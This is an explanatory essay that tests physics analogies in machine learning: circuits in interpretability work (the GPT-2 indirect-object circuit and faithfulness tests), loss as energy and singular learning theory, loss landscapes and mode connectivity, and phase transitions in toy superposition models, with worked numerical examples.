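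In an electrical circuit, changing one part also affects the parts before it, but changing a weight in a network's tenth layer can't affect an activation in its ninth during the same pass. A language model does loop in a sense, since each word it produces becomes input for the next pass, and gradient descent sends information backward during training. But a network's circuits lie within a single pass, which contains no loops, so Kirchhoff's rule about voltages around a loop doesn't apply to them.

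An engineer can usually find the amplifier in a radio because somebody designed it as a separate part and soldered its connections, but nobody designed the circuits in a trained network. Almost every component of a transformer can influence every later one, so researchers start with all of these connections and choose which to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their pruning thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The method in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the top-scoring K percent of components for each input, then keeps those that are in this group on at least P percent of inputs. Different values of K and P give different circuits in the same network.

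One technique does have a counterpart in electronics. Transistors don't obey the superposition principle, but engineers often treat them as linear for small signals around a fixed operating point. Ameisen and colleagues freeze parts of the model at their values on one prompt for a similar reason, and compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a simpler one that matches it near a chosen point. But this is ordinary calculus and isn't specific to electronics; it would work equally well on a bridge. Kirchhoff's two laws are specific to electrical circuits, and neither carries over to neural networks, so "circuit" borrows only the name from electricity.

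### The Boolean relative

A Boolean circuit consists of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Every value is 0 or 1, and one gate can feed any number of others without weakening its signal. The definition doesn't involve voltage, although engineers can build such a circuit out of transistors. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe a language model in nearly the same way, as a graph of operations connected by arrows with no loops.

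Units in a network can act as logic gates, following the same equations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as an AND gate. ReLU(1 − a) acts as a NOT gate. Any Boolean circuit can be rewritten using only these two gates, so a ReLU network can compute whatever a Boolean circuit can, with not many more units than the circuit has gates.

Units also handle numbers other than 0 and 1. A small circuit for absolute value is

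abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A small network has one input, x, two ReLU units and one output. The weights into the units are 1 and −1, and both weights out are 1. If x is 3, the units output 3 and 0, and if x is −3, they output 0 and 3, so the network outputs 3 in both cases. Changing the second output weight to −1 makes the network's output equal x.

Without the second unit, the circuit still outputs 3 when the input is 3, but it outputs 0 when the input is −3. A researcher who tried only positive inputs would conclude that the second unit wasn't part of the circuit. So what counts as the circuit depends on which inputs the researcher tests.

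A Boolean circuit is complete as drawn, but the nodes in a circuit extracted from a large network also take inputs from nodes that were left out. Researchers have to replace the missing activations with other values, such as zero, the average activation over many prompts, or the activation from one different prompt. These substitutions are called ablations, and most tests of circuits rely on them.

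### Testing a circuit by removing parts

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name. The right continuation is "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification. A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

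Wang and colleagues traced the answer backward from the output. They replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for paths where this reduced the gap between the logits. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers then checked the circuit against three criteria:

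- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model. With averages in place of everything outside it, the circuit kept 87 percent of the gap between the logits.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same heads. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or by type. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original gap.
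- **Minimality:** every head should matter. Each one changed the gap by at least 1 percent of its original size, once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the gap fell by only 5 percent, because other heads copied it instead. They also tested a simpler circuit without these backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Matching a model's output is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes all the parts the model uses.

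The account did make a successful prediction. If the model detects the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7 percent to 23 percent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

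Later tests showed that the 87 percent score depended on how the circuit was tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, noticed that Wang and colleagues had described their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more sharply than the whole model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so even when the average was good, the circuit matched the model poorly on many of them.

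Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, because this is true of every sentence in the test. Replacing them with zeros removes it, so a circuit tested with zeros must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. There may be no correct choice until someone specifies which of these tasks the circuit should explain.

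Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied three stricter tests, asking whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it leaves nothing useful for the task, and whether every edge is needed. Circuits that programmers had compiled into tiny transformers passed all three. The indirect object circuit passed none, and about 20 percent of its edges could be removed with little effect. It still matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges.

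The size of a circuit depends on how close a match the researcher requires. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the circuit for one task in a model with standard training needed 1,000 edges to reach 85 percent faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90 percent and 16,000 to reach 95 percent. These results show no natural boundary to the circuit. A model trained to resist misleading inputs needed only 2,000 edges to reach 95 percent, so some networks may have more compact circuits than others.

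A circuit found on one version of a task may not carry over to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different variants of the indirect object task. In all three models tested, for some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behavior on the other variant.

Attribution graphs have had mixed results too. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and compared the measured effects on other features with the influence the graphs showed between each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse over many layers.

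### Is there one mechanism to find?

The phrase "the circuit for indirect object identification" may wrongly suggest that the model contains a single distinct object, like the amplifier in a radio. Redundancy is one reason to doubt that it does. Suppose a network computes y = max(a, b), and a and b are both 5. Setting either one to zero leaves y at 5, so testing one input at a time would show that neither is necessary, even though setting both to zero reduces y to zero. If the network computed min(a, b) instead, setting either input to zero would reduce y to zero, and each would seem responsible for the whole result.

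Researchers can solve this by removing parts in combination, as the completeness test does, or by starting with both inputs absent and restoring one. Restoring either a or b brings y back to 5, which shows that each is sufficient. But the number of combinations doubles with every added part and reaches about 67 million for 26 heads, so researchers have to sample.

A network with redundant parts could still have one complete circuit that contains them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, question whether there is a single circuit to find. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input. On average, each of these had more than 500 consistent interpretations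 of which logic gates its neurons were computing.

The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons whose activations could stand for the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those activations had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements. In a wider set of experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

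These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so it is an easy test to pass. Two circuits also count as different if they differ by a single connection that hardly matters. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, and language models do many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them should explain why.

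*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behavior. Near a given input, the signal that decides a model's answer is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges. Even 40 edges have about a trillion subsets, so some pairs of subsets with few edges in common will have almost the same sum. If the model favors its answer by a clear margin, both subsets give that answer. But a subset can have the right sum without being a mechanism that the model uses. The proof therefore supports the claim that faithfulness is too weak a test more than the claim that models contain many mechanisms for each task.

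Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network's internal structure contains a definite explanation of its behavior. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, so two circuits with the same output may not be equally good. This would rule out many circuits that match the output by coincidence. But Méloux and colleagues also compared intermediate steps in their second experiment, and still found two algorithms that fit. They suggest a stricter rule, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's activations, with a justification for anything left out.

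Another reply is that a circuit can be useful without being unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone could treat circuits the same way and ask only that they predict and control behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise accept that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it. This is a good answer for a researcher who wants to change one behavior and can check that the change worked, but not for someone who wants to guarantee that a model can't do something, because the guarantee fails if another circuit can produce the same behavior.

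Electrical circuits can be ambiguous too, when seen only from outside. A sealed box with a resistance of 300 ohms might contain one resistor, or one of 100 ohms and one of 200 in series. Opening the box settles the matter. Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network, but they still disagree about which parts make up the circuit. The mathematics of Boolean circuits carries over to a whole network, even one as small as the absolute value example. It only partly matches the circuits that researchers extract from language models, because the extracted piece needs substitute inputs and which parts it includes depends on the test. The phrase "the circuit for indirect object identification" implies that there is only one such circuit, which is the least supported part of the claim.

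## Is the loss an energy, and does the landscape picture hold?

"Energy" is closer to its meaning in physics than "circuit" is. If someone samples a network's weights from a Boltzmann distribution, as Bayesian statisticians do, the training loss is an energy in the full mathematical sense. Ordinary training doesn't pick weights that way, so only some of the physics applies to it. The picture of separate valleys is even less reliable, because weight settings that look far apart often lie on the same flat valley floor.

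### An energy that never rises

John Hopfield's network has an exact formula for its energy. In a common version, each unit's state sᵢ is 1 if the unit is on and −1 if it is off, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. The energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum counts each pair of units twice, once in each order. To update a unit, the network multiplies every other unit's state by the weight between them and adds the results. The unit switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

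For two units with a weight of 1 between them, E = −s₁s₂, which is −1 if their states agree and 1 if they differ. Suppose unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. Unit 2's total input is 1, so updating it switches it on and lowers E from 1 to −1. Further updates change nothing.

Hopfield showed in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) that E never rises in larger networks either, provided that the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ). Updating a unit changes E by minus the product of the unit's total and the change in its state, and these two factors never have opposite signs.

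Without symmetric weights, a network may have no energy of Hopfield's kind. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite state to unit 1. If both start on and we update them in turn, starting with unit 2, the network passes through all four possible states and returns to where it began. No quantity can fall at every step around a cycle, so this network has no such energy. When Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights, the most common result was still a stable state, but some runs cycled and others wandered among similar states.

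Signals in a language model run one way only, so people who speak of its energy landscape usually mean the loss landscape instead.

### When the loss is exactly an energy

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares the loss to energy, the weights to the positions of particles, and the randomness of training to temperature. Calling the loss an energy is not very informative by itself, because any cost function can be treated as an energy. The loss also differs from physical energy in that it is not conserved. A ball that rolls into a valley gains speed and climbs the other side until friction turns its motion into heat, but when gradient descent lowers the loss, no other quantity increases to compensate.

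The correspondence becomes exact when the weights have probabilities. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, φ(w), which gives the probability of each weight setting w before they see any data. They then multiply it by the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the correct answers in the training data. If L(w) is the average negative logarithm of that probability over n examples, the product over all the examples is e^(−nL(w)). The updated probability is

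p(w) = φ(w) e^(−nL(w)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Apart from the prior, this is Boltzmann's formula with L as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. Take two weight settings that are equally likely at the start and have losses of 0.50 and 0.51. After 100 examples, the one with the lower loss is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and after 1,000 examples it is about 22,000 times as probable. Adding data has the same effect as cooling.

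The usual loss of a language model is exactly a negative log probability, so theorems about the Boltzmann distribution apply directly to Bayesian learning.

### Free energy and degenerate minima

Physicists compare valleys by their free energy, which combines depth with width. The statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out the corresponding formula for networks in what he calls singular learning theory, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews. He defines the free energy F as −log Z, leaving out the physicists' factor of temperature. To leading order,

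F = nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the minimum, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how degenerate the minimum is. A minimum is degenerate if the weights can change in many ways with little or no effect on the loss, and more degenerate minima have smaller values of λ.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by how fast the volume of low-loss weight settings around a minimum shrinks. For small ε, the volume with a loss less than ε above the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For the round bowl x² + y², the volume (here an area) is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. For x²y⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 leaves a sixteenth of the area for the bowl, but about half for x²y⁴.

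This also explains the logarithm in the formula. With n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have very little probability. The rest occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

In classical statistics, where the best setting is a single point and the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Many changes to a network's weights don't affect its output, so its λ is usually smaller. If two minima have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy, so it is more probable. A minimum with a slightly higher loss can also be more probable if its λ is small enough, but only until there are enough data for the nL term to dominate.

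Researchers can measure λ by sampling a network's weights at a low temperature T, where the average loss is about λT above the minimum. In a bowl with d directions, λ is d/2, so each direction contributes T/2, as in the equipartition theorem. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that at T = (log n)/n, n times the average loss matches the free energy to leading order. Lau and colleagues use the same temperature but keep the sampled weights close to the minimum they want to study.

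### Gradient descent is not a heat bath

Engineers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which calculates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The choice of examples adds noise to the steps, and physicists often treat this noise as heat, with a temperature proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. In 2018, Chaudhari and Soatto used Boltzmann's formula to describe the distribution that the weights eventually settle into. But they found that the energy in that formula equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, as *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) explains.

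In real networks, according to Huang and Deng, the noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and it changes from place to place. If a network fits every training example exactly, the noise disappears: the gradient is zero for every batch, so the weights stop moving, whereas a warm molecule at the bottom of a valley keeps moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports this difference in networks without nonlinear functions such as ReLU. When the training labels are free of random errors, the final weights concentrate at a point, as they do in gradient descent without noise. With such errors, the weights seem to follow a Boltzmann distribution for a while, but perhaps not in the long run.

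Training also may not reach equilibrium. At equilibrium, a system is as likely to move from one state to another as to move back, so there is no net flow between states. In stochastic gradient descent, the weights can keep circulating after the loss levels off.

Molecules and networks also differ in how long they take to leave a valley. A molecule's escape time grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the temperature. If that ratio is 10, halving the temperature makes the escape time about 22,000 times longer. Huang and Deng describe a result by Mori and colleagues that, for networks trained on squared error, the escape time follows a power law in the step size. Halving the step size therefore multiplies the escape time by the same factor, however long it was before.

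Another difference is that a network's loss depends on its training data. Partly for this reason, Huang and Deng say that the loss landscape is "not a physical Hamiltonian in a strict sense" (a Hamiltonian is a physical system's energy function). This is a smaller obstacle than the noise. Each disordered magnet has its own irregular pattern of forces, which physicists treat as random but fixed. They can treat training data the same way unless engineers change it partway through training.

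Theorists can make the loss act as an energy by changing the training algorithm. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) studies Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient computed on all the data and adds noise of equal strength in every direction. Theorists study this algorithm mainly because its long-run distribution is exactly the Boltzmann distribution. Extending a theorem about Langevin dynamics to ordinary training requires a separate argument.

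### Networks as spin glasses

The best-known attempt to derive a network's landscape from physics compares the network to a spin glass, a magnet in which an irregular mix of atom pairs tend to align or oppose each other. No arrangement satisfies every pair, so the energy landscape is very rugged. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) made this comparison in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* to try to explain why large networks reach about the same loss from different random starts.

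They began by writing a ReLU network's output as a sum over all the paths from its inputs to its output. Each active path contributes its input times the weights along it. A type of spin glass has an energy of nearly the same form, a sum of products of H variables with random coefficients, where H corresponds to the number of layers of weights. To make the two match, Choromanska and colleagues needed several assumptions:

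- Every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network many paths share each input.
- All paths are equally likely to be active, regardless of the input, although the input helps determine which ReLU units are active.
- The network could do nearly as well with far fewer distinct weights, and these would appear about equally often in all combinations along its paths.
- The average of the squared weights is fixed.

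Mathematicians had already proved that very large spin glasses of this type have the kind of landscape Ganguli describes, where almost all critical points above a certain energy are saddles. The local minima lie in a band just above the lowest energy.

To see whether networks behave the same way, the researchers trained 1,000 of them at each of five sizes on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The final losses varied widely among the smallest networks and much less among the largest, as the theory suggests. But each network had only one hidden layer, which corresponds to H = 2, and a spin glass with H = 2 has just two minima, both at the lowest energy. The experiment therefore supports the general conclusion more than the spin-glass explanation for it.

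Choromanska and colleagues themselves called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". A year later, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether some of them could be dropped. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLU, but Huang and Deng still describe the assumptions of independence and redundancy as unverified for practical networks. More recent work makes a more modest and safer use of the physics. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), it has stopped trying to derive networks from spin glasses and instead uses similar systems to study gradient descent in many dimensions.

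### Two weights and a level valley floor

A network with only two weights is enough to test the picture of hills and valleys. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should output 1 when the input is 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1, so they compute the same function with zero loss. But the valley is much steeper at (10, 0.1). The total curvature, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to a and b, equals a² + b² wherever the loss is zero, so it is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss from zero to 0.005 if we start at (1, 1), but to 0.5 if we start at (10, 0.1).

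The two points are in the same valley. All the positive solutions lie on the curve b = 1/a, so one can follow it from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without the loss rising. The straight line between them passes through (5.5, 0.55), where the output is 3.025 and the loss is about 2.05. A graph of the loss along that line would show two valleys with a hill in between, even though a level path leads around the hill.

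This landscape has a second valley, which contains the negative solutions, such as (−1, −1). Any path between the valleys must cross a = 0, where the loss is ½. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to linear networks whose layers all have the same width. With l layers and suitable data, the zero-loss solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. But if each layer has at least two units, reordering the units can move a solution from any piece to any other without changing what the network computes, so the pieces contain the same functions.

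### Sharp and flat minima

Since the 1990s, many researchers have suspected that networks in flat valleys do better on new examples. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, the weights need fewer digits, which suggests a simpler solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this argument fails for the usual measures of flatness.

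Their method applies the step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) to whole layers of weights. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying all the weights into a layer of ReLU units by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α leaves the network's output unchanged. The right choice of α can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum as large as one likes. The network still does exactly as well on new examples, so high curvature alone can't be a sign of a bad solution. The volume of the connected low-loss region doesn't work as a measure of flatness either, because it is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers.

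Dinh and colleagues acknowledged that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. One possible reason is that training reaches only some of the equivalent solutions. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with equal positive weights can reach (1, 1) but not (10, 0.1). Larger steps favor low curvature more directly, since gradient descent with step size η can't settle where the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

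Later researchers tried measures of sharpness that are unaffected by rescaling the weights. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several of them on modern image and language networks. In multiple cases, the sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data, so even with the corrected measures, flatter minima do not always generalize better.

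The learning coefficient λ avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection in another way. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates, including rescaling, don't change λ. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains that where the solutions form a smooth curve or surface, λ is half the number of directions that lead off it. In the two-weight network, only one direction leads off the curve, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The valley is narrower at (10, 0.1), but this changes the free energy only by an amount that doesn't grow with n.

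### How connected are the minima of real networks?

In 2018, two groups found that curved paths of nearly constant loss connect networks trained from different random starts, which researchers call mode connectivity. A theorem by Nguyen gives one explanation. In certain networks with activation functions like ReLU, all the weight settings below any given loss form a single connected region if the first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. This condition is demanding, since a network trained on a million images would need more than a million units in that layer.

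Straight low-loss paths are harder to find. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that there is typically none between the original weights, but that one often appears after accounting for symmetries such as the order of the units. Reordering the units was enough for some simpler networks, but it often left barriers between transformers, which have more symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotated the activation space and mixed attention heads without changing what the networks compute. They then found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between image transformers.

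In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) found curved paths between networks without aligning them first. They kept training one digit classifier while a penalty slowly pulled its weights toward those of another. Along the paths between five separately trained minima, the error varied by only about a hundredth of its maximum.

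They also distinguish the error from the loss that engineers often minimize, which is the error plus a penalty for large weights. In the two-weight network, a penalty of 0.01(a² + b²) adds 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1). With this penalty, the valley floors are no longer level, and each has a single lowest point, near (0.99, 0.99) or (−0.99, −0.99). So whether minima are isolated depends partly on whether the loss includes the penalty.

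Barriers can also reflect real differences between networks. Zhao and colleagues mention a study in which language models with no straight low-loss path between them generalized differently. The evidence rules out the picture in which every training run ends in its own bowl, but it doesn't show that all good solutions are equivalent.

### What the analogy has contributed

A defender of the landscape picture can reply that it has led to sound theory, such as that of the learning coefficient, even where the physics doesn't strictly apply. Lau and colleagues checked their estimates of the coefficient against exact values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and found them accurate. When they trained an image classifier, larger steps and smaller batches gave lower estimates of the coefficient and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to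 nearly zero. The estimates use Langevin-style noise that the researchers add, so the physics applies to the measurement even though it doesn't fully describe the training.

Sometimes the analogy leads to a correct equation for the wrong reason. Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared certain networks to an ideal gas and derived a Maxwell relation for them. In thermodynamics, such a relation equates two rates of change, such as how a gas's entropy changes with volume and how its pressure changes with temperature. Their relation held to within about 3 percent in an image classifier. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) later showed that it follows from a symmetry of the training process and doesn't require a Boltzmann distribution.

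In Bayesian learning, and in training with suitable added noise, the loss plays the same mathematical role as energy does in physics. In ordinary training the match is only partial, and claims about temperature, equilibrium or escape times need their own evidence. The landscape picture needs more caution than the word "energy", because a drawing with two horizontal axes can't show the many directions in which a real valley continues, and the slopes in the drawing depend on how someone chose to scale the weights.

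## Are sudden changes in training phase transitions?

A few sudden changes in training are known to be phase transitions, all in simplified networks where researchers have worked out what happens as the system becomes infinitely large. For most of the others, the only evidence is a steep curve. The question is hard to answer partly because researchers use "phase transition" in four ways.

| Use | What changes abruptly | What varies |
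|---|---|---|
| Strict sense | The free energy or one of its derivatives | Temperature or another control parameter, in an infinitely large system |
| Bayesian transition | The most probable region of weight space | The number of training examples |
| Dynamical transition | The loss, or the network's internal structure | The number of training steps |
| Score jump | A score on a benchmark | Usually the size of the model |

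Dynamical and Bayesian transitions don't have to occur together. An engineer can run a million training steps on the same thousand examples, so a dynamical transition can happen while the Bayesian probabilities stay fixed. Language models usually see each piece of text only about once, so the number of training steps and the number of examples grow together, but gradient descent still doesn't pick weights according to the Bayesian probabilities.

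### A phase diagram for two features

Elhage and colleagues said they used "phase change" to mean any "discontinuous change", not in the technical sense that requires infinite system size. They did borrow the phase diagram, which for water shows the temperatures and pressures at which it is ice, liquid or steam.

"Toy Models of Superposition" maps the outcomes of training for the smallest version of its toy model, which has two features and one dimension. The researchers varied how often the features were active, from always to one time in a hundred, and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The network either didn't represent the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored both features in opposite directions. The borders between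 these outcomes looked sharp.

The case of equal importance is simple enough to work out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. If the first feature gets the dimension to itself, the network restores it perfectly. Its best guess for the other feature is always the average, p/2, so the average squared error is the variance:

dedicated dimension: p/3 − p²/4

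If the features share the dimension and the bias is zero, the network makes errors only when both are active. It then outputs the difference for the larger feature and zero for the smaller, so both outputs are wrong by the smaller value. The square of that value averages 1/6, which gives

shared dimension: p²/3

When features are active a tenth of the time, sharing a dimension gives a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.031 for a dedicated dimension. When they are always active, the losses are 0.333 and 0.083. The two loss curves cross at p = 4/7 (about 0.571), where p is the probability that a feature is active. The lowest achievable loss follows the sharing curve below that point and the dedicated curve above it, so its slope drops from 0.381 to 0.048 at the crossing. Tuning the bias would slightly reduce the loss from sharing and move the crossing to a somewhat higher p. If the second feature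 is only a tenth as important as the first, the curves cross at p = 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change because the derivative of the best loss is discontinuous. But taking the lower of any two curves that cross at an angle produces the same kind of kink. Suppose one phone plan costs 10 cents a minute and another costs $10 a month plus 5 cents a minute. The cheapest possible bill has a kink at 200 minutes, where its slope drops from 10 cents a minute to 5, but this isn't a phase transition. In small systems, physicists find such kinks only at absolute zero, where the free energy equals the lowest energy, and any higher temperature smooths them out.

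Calling a change "first-order" does add something if it means that the old arrangement can persist after another becomes better. Pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar with five features in a plane. When they made one feature rare enough, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with the rare feature left out. Training often ended in an arrangement that was not the best, so they had to fit each model several times. They used the failed runs to trace the loss curves of the competing arrangements and saw that the curves crossed.

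The phase diagram therefore only partly matches a physicist's. It maps which solution is best and, like a physicist's diagram, has competing minima, but it involves no temperature or infinite limit. Elhage and colleagues also compared their polygons and polyhedra to the many crystal forms of ice, though only "in a vaguely similar way".

### A Bayesian transition in numbers

A Bayesian transition is closer to the physics because it has a free energy, F = nL + λ log n, in which n is the number of examples, L the loss and λ the learning coefficient. Suppose that a network has two minima. Minimum A has a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 1, while minimum B has a lower loss of 0.100 but a λ of 5. With 1,000 examples, F is 116.9 for A and 134.5 for B, so A is about 45 million times as probable. With 10,000 examples, F is 1,109 for A and 1,046 for B, and B is overwhelmingly more probable. The two are equal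 when

0.010 n = 4 log n

which happens near n = 3,230.

The switch is fast but not instantaneous, with the probability of B rising from 10 percent at about 2,980 examples to 90 percent at about 3,480. If a network consisted of 100 copies of this structure that had to switch together, like the molecules in freezing water, the same rise would take about five examples.

A Bayesian transition therefore follows the same equations as a first-order transition in physics. In a single finite network, it is a smooth version of a first-order transition. It is a phase transition in the strict sense only if the number of weights that reorganize together can grow without limit. The formula for F also leaves out constant terms and works best for large n, so a predicted switch needs checking.

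### From pentagon to hexagon

Zhongtian Chen and colleagues carried out such a check in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using six features in two dimensions with exactly one feature active at a time. They proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The hexagon represents all six features and has a loss of 0.04819, while the pentagon leaves one out and has a loss of 0.06874. The three parameters that set the omitted feature's direction and bias can vary freely without affecting the loss. Each of these free parameters lowers λ by ½, so λ is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon.

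The hexagon also needs longer feature directions, and the researchers' prior made large weights less probable, which adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's. The two shapes are equally probable when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

or at about 601 examples. Without the constant, the answer would be about 445, so it matters a good deal at this scale.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets of each size, and classified the samples by their number of corners. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. For these two shapes alone, the formula implies that the hexagon's share rises from about 10 percent at 480 examples to 90 percent at 720, so the switch is gradual in this very small network. Below about 400 examples, their classification became unreliable.

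They then trained the same model by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started 30 runs near a square, so that the weights would pass through several shapes, and another 400 at weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples. In both sets, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched the losses of known critical points and dropped quickly between them. About a quarter of the 30 runs had such a drop. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient, so training moved from simpler solutions with a high loss to more complex ones with a low loss.

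The same shapes explain both kinds of transition in this model, but a transition of one kind doesn't always have a counterpart of the other. No run of gradient descent moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples, according to the formula. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier may separate the shapes, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any one step.

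They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian one between the same regions. The hypothesis would fail if the loss and λ dropped together, because the new region would then be more accurate and simpler, and so, apart from the constant terms, more probable at every n. The researchers found no such case, but they called their analysis inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed, because the predicted switch came at so few examples. The hypothesis is about neural networks in general, but this evidence comes from one toy model.

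### Plateaus and steep drops

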